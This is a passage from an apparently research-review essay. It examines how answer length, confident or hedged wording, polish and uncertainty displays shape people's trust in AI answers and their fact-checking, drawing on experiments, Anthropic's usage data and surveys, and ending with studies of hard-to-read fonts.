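Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length and the expressed confidence of AI explanations independently. In their main experiment, 179 people each saw a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. One question asked what two carts have in common just after one hits the other and sticks to it (their velocity). Each answer came with a long explanation, a short one or none, and its wording was unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Answers without an explanation had about nine words.

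Steyvers and colleagues found that participants were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. The added words did not change the answer or make it more likely to be right. They also did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The study measured this with AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Participants averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favored no effect of length on AUC. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78.

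Ease of reading probably doesn't explain the effect of length. Nine words are easier to read than a hundred words about momentum, so if ease produced confidence, people should have trusted the bare answers most, but they trusted them least. They may instead have taken an explanation as a sign that the model knew the answer. That would often be sensible with a human expert, but these models also wrote explanations for their wrong answers, which made up 37% to 50% of the total, depending on the model.

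The experiment measured belief, and the researchers told participants not to look up the short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. They had no other source of information, and rejecting the model's answer did not make them more accurate. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39% of the time.

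Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, instead measured how well people detect errors. They gave 24 people 15 problems adapted from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking. Each problem came with ChatGPT's step-by-step analysis and yes-or-no conclusion, and participants judged whether ChatGPT was right. In seven of the problems, the researchers had put an error into the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged. Participants could catch these errors without an outside source by noticing that the conclusion did not follow from the analysis.

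| | Short answers | Medium answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right answers that people accepted | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

These are estimates from a statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. They seem to favor medium-length answers, as Friedman and colleagues had predicted, but the evidence is weak. The intervals for wrong answers are wide and overlap. The researchers did not set the lengths in advance, but split ChatGPT's answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by word count. The seven wrong answers concerned different problems and averaged only two or three per group, so one especially obvious mistake in the medium group could have produced much of the difference.

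The study is still a reason not to assume that short answers make people more careful. It also gives no sign that longer explanations help people find mistakes, even when the explanation contradicts the conclusion. Some participants did notice the contradiction, and one described a switch at the end of an otherwise sound analysis.

Readers may not realize that length affects them. When participants in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) were asked what they had based their judgments of posts on, only 26% mentioned length, while 79% mentioned writing style and 61% formatting. Length may have mattered less there because the task was different. But people often have little insight into what influences them, so their answers are poor evidence of which features matter.

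### Confident and hedged wording

In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, confident wording had an even clearer effect than length. For all three language models tested, people rated answers that began with "I am not sure" lowest, those that began with "I am somewhat sure" higher, and those that began with "I am sure" highest.

An earlier study, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), found that an answer's opening words can greatly change whether people are willing to rely on it. The share willing to do so was 4% when the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The shares are all multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from only about 25 judgments. Differences of a few points between similar phrases therefore mean little, but the difference between 4% and 88% is far too large to be chance.

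Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, used a similar task with people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?", and only the opening words of an AI response, such as "I think it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer themselves. This isolates expressed confidence unusually well, because participants had no answer to judge and almost no text that could be easy or hard to read.

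When the opening words expressed strong confidence, people chose to rely on the response 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues also report that people rely even more on plain openings, such as "The answer is...", than on explicit claims of certainty. Language models rarely state their confidence unless asked, and readers seem to take a plain statement as a confident one. The false claim that poetry boosts memory by 27% was a plain statement.

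The Japanese results also suggest that people adjust to hedges they see often. Language models hedge more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on hedged responses in Japanese than in English. If chatbots hedged nearly everything, English speakers might come to ignore hedges too.

Rathi's team estimated the resulting risk by multiplying how often people relied on strongly worded responses by how often such responses were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives about 7.5% in English (66% times 11%) and 11.7% in Japanese. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so the reliance figures are now more useful than the combined ones. However, the reliance figures are based on what people said they would do, and someone who says they would look up an answer might not do so when busy.

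Confident wording affects whether readers notice errors as well as whether they believe an answer. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in assertive answers. Most of these studies suggest that readers respond to the meaning of confident wording rather than to how easy it is to process. Any difference in reading ease between "I am sure" and "I am not sure" is too small to plausibly explain such large effects.

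### When hedging improves decisions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether hedges help people make better decisions. They asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, and 290 of the participants also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Microsoft's Copilot had generated the answers in 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong. In one group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

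First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of correct decisions from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant. A further analysis suggested that correct decisions rose because people accepted fewer wrong answers.

However, people without any AI answers were right 74% of the time, so the hedges did little more than undo the harm of a system that was wrong half the time. The researchers added the hedges at random to both right and wrong answers. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly cast doubt on correct answers. They could also put people off a useful tool, since those who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future (2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for those who saw no hedges).

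Hedges should be more useful if they appear mainly on doubtful answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence tracked the model's accuracy more closely, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People who know an answer is doubtful still need to find a better one, so it matters whether hedges lead them to check.

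### Whether hedges and uncertainty displays change checking

Kim's participants could open the links in an answer or search the web, and their use of either did not differ significantly between the groups with and without hedges. But within the group that saw first-person hedges, people reported doing their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. So a hedge may affect which answers people check more than how much they check overall.

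The study also shows that people's reports of their own checking can be unreliable. Participants said they had based their decision partly on reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, depending on the group, but the logs recorded a click on a link for only 31% to 35%. One participant's comment suggests that some may have counted reading the links' titles as reading the sources.

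A pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found that expressed uncertainty had a much larger effect on checking. Participants answered quiz questions with help from ChatGPT and could press a button to see the source. They pressed it 70% of the time when the answer began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it did not. After seeing the source, they accepted 58% of the answers whose source was relevant and 16% of those whose source was not.

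But the study had only six participants, and one pattern is hard to explain. According to a calculation from the published averages, participants who did not open the source accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one. They should not have been able to tell which sources were relevant without opening them. The result is a reason to run a larger study, but the 40-point difference is not a usable estimate.

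*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* provides better evidence because it logged what 192 people did as they answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model. The model was right half the time, and participants could open its links or search the web. Everyone received the same answer text. One group saw only the text, a second saw a bar with an uncertainty score for the whole answer, and a third saw the uncertain words highlighted in red. The fourth saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

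| | Text only | Highlighted words | Diagram of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 73% | 67% |
| Opened a link | 56% | No significant change | 32% |
| Searched the web | 34% | No significant change | 25% |
| Gave the right answer | 66% | 65% | 65% |

The highlighting changed agreement but not checking, and the diagram did the reverse, which is good evidence that agreement and checking can change separately. A study that measured only agreement would have missed the diagram's effect.

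The diagram result comes closest to showing that a well-organized presentation can suppress checking, but it does not support the idea that people skip checks because they feel sure. People who saw the diagram were no more confident in the AI's answers than those who saw only text, and they were less confident in their own answers (4.0 compared with 4.3 on a five-point scale). They may have felt that the diagram already served as a check. One participant reported not verifying because the AI tool had summarized all the key information. In terms of the checking formula, the diagram may have lowered the expected benefit of a search without changing the perceived chance of error.

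The diagram also added information to the text by giving scores and showing which arguments opposed the claim. Using that information instead of searching could be reasonable, except that it came from the same model that had written the answer. The drop in checking did not measurably reduce accuracy, possibly because the questions were so hard that searching often failed to settle them. One participant who described checking carefully and felt very confident got half of the questions right.

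### Prose quality and presentation

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), an early study of ChatGPT's programming answers, shows how hard it is to separate style from content. Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% wordy. When 12 people compared some of these answers with human ones, they preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, partly because the answers were thorough and well written. They overlooked the mistakes in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time.

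Participants preferred the human answers about two times in three, so good prose was usually not enough to make them choose the AI answer. The study measured preference and error detection, but because the human and AI answers differed in content, length and accuracy as well as style, it could not show whether people would have found more mistakes in a clumsier version of the same answer. Its error rate is for an early version of ChatGPT and is a poor guide to the accuracy of current models.

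In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) found that a text can gain credibility while it loses evidence. They passed texts through chains of 100 steps. At each step, a language model received the previous version and passed on the important parts. The researchers tracked 26 facts and other details in one text, a news article about a plan to renovate three libraries, and on average about nine survived. Names and the main sum of money tended to last, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear.

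People who read the relayed texts rated them as more credible and more polished than other people rated the originals, but they recalled the facts less well. This suggests that polish may make a text more credible, since readers seem to have favored smoother texts that gave them less information. But the relayed texts were also shorter and had lost hedges and competing points of view. For example, readers have less reason to doubt a plan if the article no longer mentions a councilman's warning about cost overruns. The higher credibility may come from these omissions rather than from the prose.

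*Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) varied how text appeared on the screen. People found AI writing tools more trustworthy when the words appeared in reading order than when they appeared backwards or in a random order. This held at slow, medium and fast speeds. Text that fills in backwards is surely harder to follow, so the result fits the fluency account. But such text is also very odd, and several participants connected trust with how natural or human the tool seemed. Participants rated the tools, not the truth of particular claims.

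Some readers may also take polish as a sign that a machine wrote the text, rather than as a sign of competence, and trust it less. In the study of LinkedIn posts, people who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated AI-altered posts slightly less trustworthy than human-written ones, while those who said they had not rated them slightly more trustworthy. The correlation was weak (r = −0.18), and the researchers did not vary how suspicious readers were, so it may reflect other differences between them.

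No published experiment appears to have varied headings or bullet points alone and then measured belief, error detection or checking, although they are among the most visible features of chatbot answers. Such an experiment would be easy to run by showing some people plain paragraphs and others the same sentences as a formatted list. The votes on compar:IA suggest that people prefer formatted answers, but they don't measure whether people believe those answers more.

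### Fluent fabrications, AI labels and an evidence display

Zhang and colleagues tested their idea of a "Fluency Trap" by asking 81 people to rate short academic summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The summaries were about the history of silk, the chemistry of matcha tea and quantum computing. Some were accurate, and others contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" in China or a molecule called "Theanine-B". The researchers matched the false summaries to the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style, and excluded people who described themselves as experts on the topics.

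Each person read one summary on each topic. One summary came with no signal, one with a banner labeling it AI-generated, and one with an evidence sidebar. For a true summary, the sidebar marked all five claims as verified and listed the sources. For a false one, it showed no verified evidence.

| Signal | Topics of false summaries | Rating | Topics of true summaries | Rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
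| None | Silk, matcha | 6.28 | Quantum computing | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| AI banner | Quantum computing | 5.04 | Silk, matcha | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Evidence display | Matcha | 3.93 | Silk, quantum computing | 8.08 | +4.15 |

With no signal, people rated the false summaries slightly higher than the true ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published effect size suggests the data are compatible with an actual gap (true minus false) of anywhere from about −1.6 to +0.6. Participants were therefore poor at spotting the fabrications, though they may have had a slight ability to do it.

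This does not show that fluency misled them, because all the summaries were fluent and there was no clumsy version for comparison. Someone who knows little about Chinese history could not tell from a short summary, even a badly written one, that the Hua Dynasty is invented. If a clumsy version had also been rated about 6.3, fluency would have made no difference. Some participants' comments suggest that style mattered. One found the texts "believable and well written", and another judged accuracy partly by how well the text flowed. But as with length, people's explanations of their own judgments are weak evidence of what caused those judgments.

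The gaps are hard to compare because, for each signal, the false and true summaries were about different topics. A gap may therefore partly reflect how believable people find each topic. Suppose people rate summaries about quantum computing one point lower than those about silk or matcha because quantum computing sounds stranger. Adjusting for this would make the gap +0.50 with no signal and +0.66 with the banner, and the banner's apparent benefit would almost disappear. This bias is hypothetical, but the design cannot rule it out.

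Zhang's team argues that labels such as "Made with AI" make people distrust accurate text too, and cites other research on news headlines that supports this. But in this experiment, participants rated the true summaries higher with the banner (6.70) than without it (5.78). The topics differed here too, so the result is weak evidence either way about how labels affect trust in accurate text.

The effect of the evidence display is too large to come from a modest difference between topics. However, the researchers set the display by hand, so it was always correct. The gap of 4.15 therefore shows that people will use an accurate signal when they have one. Participants did not have to open a source or check anything themselves, and the researchers did not record whether the display would have made them more or less likely to do so.

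A real system would have to work out which claims have support. Zhang's team built one that searches the web for sources for each claim and lowers the score if the model gives contradictory answers when asked the same question five times. They tested it on 200 AI answers, 41 of which another language model had judged false. The system's AUC was 0.535, meaning it would score a true answer above a false one only about 54% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, from 0.43 to 0.64, includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing.

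The search for sources by itself had an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, because many web pages support popular misconceptions. The test for contradictions did somewhat better, at 0.60, but it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. The full system also took 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is slow for a conversation. If people trusted a display based on this system as much as they trusted the perfect one, it would often make false claims look verified.

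Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, use the phrase "fluency trap" for a different finding. They collected 918 judgments of news fragments from 154 people, who rated how legitimate each fragment seemed and whether a human or a machine had written it. Text from GPT-4 seemed the most human, scoring 0.20 on a scale where lower means more human-like, while the other models scored between 0.44 and 0.58. The study neither varied nor measured the fluency of the texts. Fluency is also not an obvious explanation, since GPT-4o, a later model from the same company, scored 0.47, about the same as a much smaller model from Mistral. Overall, people did not rate AI fragments as significantly more or less legitimate than human ones.

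### Experiments that isolate ease of processing

The recent experiments that come closest to isolating ease of processing use video. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed people an educational video in which an actor explained facts about viruses. For some viewers, the researchers laid a faint moving copy of the picture over the original, which made the video harder to watch without changing the script. Viewers then rated how easy the video was to process and how accurate, authentic and believable it was.

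In two experiments, with 333 and 355 people, the distorted picture made the video feel harder to process and seem less credible. This supports the link from ease to judged truth with a longer and more natural message than the single sentences of most laboratory studies. The results apply to AI answers only in a limited way. A faulty picture may make a video seem less authentic, which was one of the three ratings, without making its facts seem less true. The experiments also compared a normal video with a damaged one, so they show that unusual difficulty lowers credibility, not that unusual polish raises it.

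A further experiment with 365 people replaced the actor's face, voice or both with AI-generated versions. These reduced credibility but had no detectable effect on how easy the video felt to process, so something else must have caused the drop, perhaps a sense that the face or voice was unnatural. A change in belief therefore doesn't by itself show that ease caused it, even when the script stays the same and only the presentation changes.

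The main experiments differ in how much else changed along with the feature of interest:

| Study | What varied | What else differed | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Length of explanation | Number of reasons, reading time | Belief, telling right from wrong |
| Friedman and colleagues | Length of answer | The problem and its error | Error detection |
| Rathi and colleagues | Expressed confidence | Almost nothing | Stated choice to rely or look up |
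| Kim and colleagues | Expressed confidence | Almost nothing | Belief, accuracy, checking |
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Display of uncertainty | Layout, added scores and arguments | Belief, accuracy, checking |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Relaying by AI | Facts, hedges, length | Credibility, recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Label or evidence display | Topic | Belief |
| Wegmann and colleagues | Clarity of the picture | Signs of a faulty recording | Felt ease, credibility |

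None of the experiments with written AI answers isolates the effect of ease. Only the video experiments with the distorted picture do, and they measured belief rather than checking. The studies of confident wording are well controlled, but they are evidence that people accept what an answer implies about its own reliability, not evidence about ease. The studies of length suggest that something other than ease is responsible, since people placed more confidence in answers that took more work to read. A developer who wanted to reduce overreliance would therefore have better grounds for changing how certain an answer sounds than for making its sentences harder to read.

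## What usage data and surveys show about checking

People leave many AI answers unchecked, but usage data and surveys do not establish that polish is the reason. Anthropic found less visible checking in conversations where Claude produced a document, program or similar product. It did not measure how finished these products looked, and users may have tested them outside the chat. In one survey, almost half of users said they stop questioning an answer that sounds right, but "sounds right" could mean smoothly written or plausible.

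### Anthropic's AI Fluency Index

In Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), "fluency" means skill in using AI, not ease of processing. Anthropic uses a list of 24 behaviors that it regards as signs of safe and effective use, 11 of which are visible in a chat. It sampled 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. A language model recorded whether each of the 11 behaviors occurred at any point in each conversation.

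Three of the 11 behaviors involve evaluating Claude's work. Users pointed out missing context in 20.3% of conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and checked facts in 8.7%. All three were rarer in the 1,209 conversations that produced an artifact, such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

| Behavior | With artifact | Without artifact | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
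| Identifies missing context | 15.8% | 21.0% | −5.2 |
| Checks facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
| Questions reasoning | 13.0% | 16.2% | −3.1 |
| Clarifies the goal | 64.0% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Specifies the format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
| Gives examples of good output | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 |
| Refines the work over several turns | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |

(Some differences do not match the percentages exactly because of rounding.)

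The drop in evaluation is unlikely to be due to chance. Fact-checking was about 40% less common with an artifact, and a rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 5.1 percentage points for that drop.

These users also gave more direction and refined the work more often, so they were not less engaged in general. Refinement usually goes with more evaluation. Users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9% of the conversations in which they refined the work and in only 3.2% of the others. Based on the higher rate of refinement alone, questioning should have been about 1.4 percentage points more common in artifact conversations, but it was 3.1 points less common.

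Some press coverage claimed more than the data showed. The Decoder reported that users check accuracy less often the more polished the output looks. But Anthropic compared conversations with and without artifacts and did not measure how polished the output was in either. Claude's ordinary answers are also grammatical and neatly laid out. ThePrint mistook the 3.1-point difference for the share of users who question an artifact, which would make questioning seem about a quarter as common as it was.

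### Other explanations for the artifact result

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished, but offers two other explanations. Facts may matter less in these tasks, such as when someone is designing an app's layout rather than writing a legal analysis. Or users may evaluate artifacts in ways Anthropic cannot see, such as running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* calls the pattern "the artifact effect" but says the data are correlational.

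A difference in tasks could explain the whole gap in fact-checking. Suppose users check facts in 12% of conversations where facts matter and 3% of the rest, regardless of how the output looks. If facts matter in 28% of conversations with artifacts and 69% of conversations without artifacts, the fact-checking rates would be 5.5% and 9.2%, matching Anthropic's findings. That difference in tasks is large, but plausible if many of the artifacts were apps and designs.

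There is some direct evidence that people check AI output outside the chat. In a follow-up, Anthropic asked 129 people from its training program, Claude Academy, how they vetted Claude's work. They most often compared it with something outside the conversation, such as a source, a test, another person or another AI system. People who sign up for training are probably more careful than most users, but interviewees in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) described similar habits. One routinely took the model's answer and went "somewhere else to verify it".

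Artifacts are also easier to test than most answers. If a user clicks a button in a new app, finds that it does nothing and asks Claude to fix it, they have checked the work. The classifier might count this as refinement rather than as checking facts or questioning reasoning. If so, the high rate of refinement in artifact conversations would include some of the checking that appears to be missing.

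People who use Claude to produce artifacts may also differ from those who don't. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that existing trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether participants verified an answer. If trusting users are more willing to let Claude write a whole report, they would check it less even if it looked rough.

Anthropic could narrow down these explanations by comparing conversations about the same kind of task, such as those where Claude delivered a market report as a document and those where it delivered one as a chat message. It could also compare conversations that included artifacts with conversations by the same user that didn't. Neither comparison would show whether users checked the output outside the chat.

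### Confident wording in chat logs

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* examines the features of individual answers, using public collections of conversations with several chatbots. A language model classified the user's next message after each answer. In 368,644 cases, the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. In 28.7% of these cases, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. This rate is not comparable with Anthropic's, which counts conversations rather than replies and uses different definitions.

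Requests for support were not clearly rarer after answers with confident phrases such as "I am certain", so the data do not clearly show that confident wording discourages checking. The ratio of these requests to acceptances was 0.96 times the ratio after other answers (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.11). Objections were slightly more common after confident wording (1.08 times). Requests for support were slightly more common after answers that referred to research or experts (1.18 times), although such references could also make an answer seem reliable.

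These results do not refute the experiments in which confident wording increased reliance. Readers tend to take a plain statement as confident, so they probably found many answers in the comparison group confident too. Models may also use emphatic wording in different situations, such as after a user has objected. The analysis accounted for the opening topic, the model and the length of the answer, but could not account for everything that makes a user doubt a claim.

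The setting predicted users' replies somewhat better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted them well. Among longer conversations, 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help were in the top tenth for requests and objections, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a request for writing. This supports the idea that tasks affect visible checking, but it does not show whether they explain Anthropic's result. The rate of checking would tend to be lower if many of the artifacts were documents, and might be higher if many were code.

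### Confidence and critical thinking at work

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them.

The workers also rated their confidence that AI could do the task, from 1 to 5. Each additional point was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a log-odds coefficient of −0.69). For example, a 60% chance of reporting it would fall to about 43% with one more point. Workers' confidence in their own ability to do the task and to evaluate the output was associated with more reported critical thinking. General trust in AI made no detectable difference once the analysis included confidence about the particular task.

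This fits the idea that people check less when they think an error is unlikely. But Lee and colleagues did not ask where the confidence came from. It could come from good prose or from a long record of correct answers to similar requests.

The reasons that participants gave for not thinking critically correspond to the terms of the checking formula:

- 83 of the 319 mentioned trust in or reliance on AI, which implies a low estimated chance of error.
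- 58 said they had trouble inspecting the output, often because they did not know the subject, which makes a check less likely to find an error.
- 55 described the task as trivial, so an error would do little harm.
- 44 lacked time, which makes a check more costly.

None of the categories concerns the look or wording of the output. However, 87 participants mentioned, when explaining why AI saved effort, that it organizes information and presents it in a readable form. It is unknown whether they checked such output less.

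"Critical thinking" here covers much more than checking, including setting a goal, improving a prompt and adjusting the tone of a draft. Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused less effort overall with less effort in critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. An easy task that went well could therefore look like a lapse in scrutiny. The sample was also young, with 72% of participants under 35.

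### Answers that "sound right"

F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) comes closer to asking about the form of the answer. The company, which sells security products, surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and Britain in April 2026. Between 1,045 and 1,165 of them, all AI users, answered the questions about checking. Asked why they don't question an answer, 47.3% chose the statement that they don't question it further if it "sounds right". The next most common reason, chosen by 22.6%, was that they rely on chatbots more for quick answers than careful ones.

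"Sounds right" could describe smooth prose or a claim that fits what the person already knows. A cook who reads that pasta takes ten minutes to boil may accept it because it matches their experience. Among people who check, 53.5% said they use their own knowledge, so some may have compared the answer with what they know and then reported that it sounded right.

The ranking also depends on the question. When F-Secure asked what stops people from checking, the most common reply was having no reliable source to check against (37.5%), ahead of the answer already being good enough (34.4%). People may not know their own reasons with either question, and choosing from a list makes it easy to pick one that sounds sensible. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), where people described their habits in their own words, 11% said they did not verify outputs at all, but only 3%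 explained why.

F-Secure's published results do not support its conclusion that the decision to check depends on how confident a response sounds and not on its subject. The results do not compare confident answers with hesitant ones, or serious subjects with trivial ones. Other surveys suggest that the subject does matter. For example, 116 of Lee's participants said that possible bad outcomes had led them to think critically. F-Secure also has a commercial interest in showing that people use chatbots carelessly, although this does not make its figures wrong.

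### How often people say they check

Surveys give very different estimates of checking, largely because they ask different questions. In F-Secure's survey, 35.5% of users said they rarely or never check, and 29.9% said they check regularly. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, and only 39 said they never verify answers, while 14 said they always do. Its question covered seven possible steps, including talking to a friend, so even an occasional conversation could count as verification. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot.

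Warren and colleagues also asked whether people assume AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise. The average answer was 3.10, close to the middle of the scale. The most common reason for checking was to make sure information for their own use was accurate (58.5%), and 38.9% mentioned an important or high-stakes subject. Consumers in a survey for the Finnish government agency Traficom, *Artificial intelligence is becoming more common in everyday life* (2026), also said they treat AI information with caution and check it against other sources.

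People may overstate how much they check AI output because checking sounds responsible. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment on hedged medical answers did overstate it.

People may also leave an answer unchecked without strongly believing it. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) found that only 12 of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information had cross-checked it, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. The chatbot users were also less likely to follow the advice. Some may have read the answer out of curiosity and had no reason to check advice they did not plan to follow.

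### What this evidence adds to experiments

Logs and surveys cover people's own work, whereas experiments usually assign questions that participants have little reason to care about. One salesperson in Lee's survey had a daily sales quota and feared losing the job for missing it, and that pressure is hard to recreate in a laboratory. Logs and surveys therefore help researchers see where people often leave output unchecked and which obstacles to checking an experiment should include.

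These studies are most convincing where different methods agree. Participants in Anthropic's follow-up named lack of expertise as a bigger barrier than lack of time. More of Lee's participants mentioned trouble inspecting the output than mentioned time pressure, and F-Secure's respondents most often lacked a reliable source. Many people seem to leave answers unchecked partly because they do not know how to judge them. Making the prose less smooth would not give them the knowledge or sources they lack. Polish might still influence these people most, because they have little else to go on, but none of these studies tested that.

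A chatbot company could randomly assign users to see the same report as a finished document or as plain text during normal use. It could then record what they checked in the chat and ask them a few days later what they checked elsewhere. Comparing users' behavior before and after releasing a model with a plainer style would be less informative, because the new model would probably also differ in accuracy.

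## Whether making output harder to process restores scrutiny

Harder-to-read text does not reliably help people learn or reason better, and in one proofreading task it made them miss more typing errors. It might make readers of AI answers more suspicious, but it also makes the answers harder to check and doesn't show where the errors are. Slowing the output down and highlighting doubtful passages have had mixed results. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer looks more promising, though it takes more effort and only works when they have some idea of the answer.

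### Hard-to-read fonts as a study aid

Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulty" for obstacles that make learning more effortful but improve later memory. Spreading study sessions over time is a well-supported example. In 2011, Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported that hard-to-read fonts are another. According to *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* (Geller, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), fonts such as Comic Sans and Monotype Corsiva improved memory in the laboratory and in high school classes on several subjects. Changing a font costs almost nothing, so researchers soon promoted the idea to schools.

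A team at RMIT University later designed a font, Sans Forgetica, for this purpose. Its letters slant backward and have gaps that readers have to fill in. Cui and Liu (2022), in *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font*, count thirteen studies of it. The font sometimes helped people recognize single words they had studied, mainly when they did not expect a test, but it did not help them remember or understand whole passages.

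Cui and Liu's first experiment, with 66 students, shows how a font can appear to improve memory without doing so. The students recognized 78% of the words they had studied in Sans Forgetica and 75% of those they had studied in Arial. But they also seemed slightly more willing to call any word in Sans Forgetica familiar, including new ones. They could tell studied words from new ones about equally well in both fonts (d′ was 2.32 for Sans Forgetica and 2.26 for Arial). A second experiment found a higher d′ for words tested in Sans Forgetica, but Cui and Liu still conclude that the font plays a limited role at best.

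The wider evidence is just as discouraging. In 2018, Xie and colleagues pooled 25 articles covering 3,135 participants and estimated that disfluency had practically no effect on recall (−0.01 standard deviations). Experiments on whether hard-to-read fonts improve reasoning found a striking effect early on but none in much larger samples.

### When blurring helps memory

Making text harder to read can help people remember it under narrow conditions. In two experiments by Geller and colleagues, each with 216 people, participants saw strings of letters and decided whether each was a real word. The strings were clear, slightly blurred or heavily blurred. Participants then took a surprise memory test.

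The researchers wanted to know which stage of reading the blur slowed. They therefore split the response times into two parts, μ and τ, which add up to the average time. The first reflects typical speed, and the second reflects how many unusually slow responses there are. In the first experiment, slight blur added about 16 milliseconds to μ and left τ unchanged, which suggests it delayed only the early stage of making out the letters. Heavy blur added 107 milliseconds to μ and increased τ by about half, so it probably also affected later stages that take more attention. (Psychologists disagree about how closely these numbers correspond to stages of thought.)

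People later recognized the heavily blurred words slightly better, with a d′ about 0.1 higher. Slight blur made no difference. In a third experiment, 432 people decided whether words named animals, and blur improved memory only for common words. People were most often very slow to respond to heavily blurred rare words, yet they remembered them no better than clear ones. Extra effort is therefore not enough to improve memory, perhaps because identifying the word uses up people's attention.

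These results offer little support for blurring a chatbot's answers. The gain is small, and it is hard to know in advance how much blur would produce it. The gain is also only in memory for single words, and a reader can remember seeing "27%" without questioning whether it is right.

### Motivation, false memories and missed typing errors

In *Demotivated, but still attentive*, Tietz, Müller and colleagues (2025) used a longer text, a German science article of 2,780 words. They gave it to 151 people, nearly all students, in one of three fonts. They interrupted the readers 14 times to ask whether their minds were wandering and how motivated they felt.

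| | Black Arial | Gray italic Comic Sans | Gray italic script font |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation made reading difficult (1–6) | 2.69 | 3.45 | 5.75 |
| Minds wandering when asked | 33% | 35% | 37% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| Motivation while reading (1–6) | 4.32 | 3.90 | 3.57 |

Only the differences in reading difficulty and motivation were statistically significant. The data on mind-wandering were about 18 times more likely if the font had no effect than if it had one, and the data on comprehension were about seven times more likely. The experiment did not reproduce an earlier study's finding that gray Comic Sans reduced mind-wandering.

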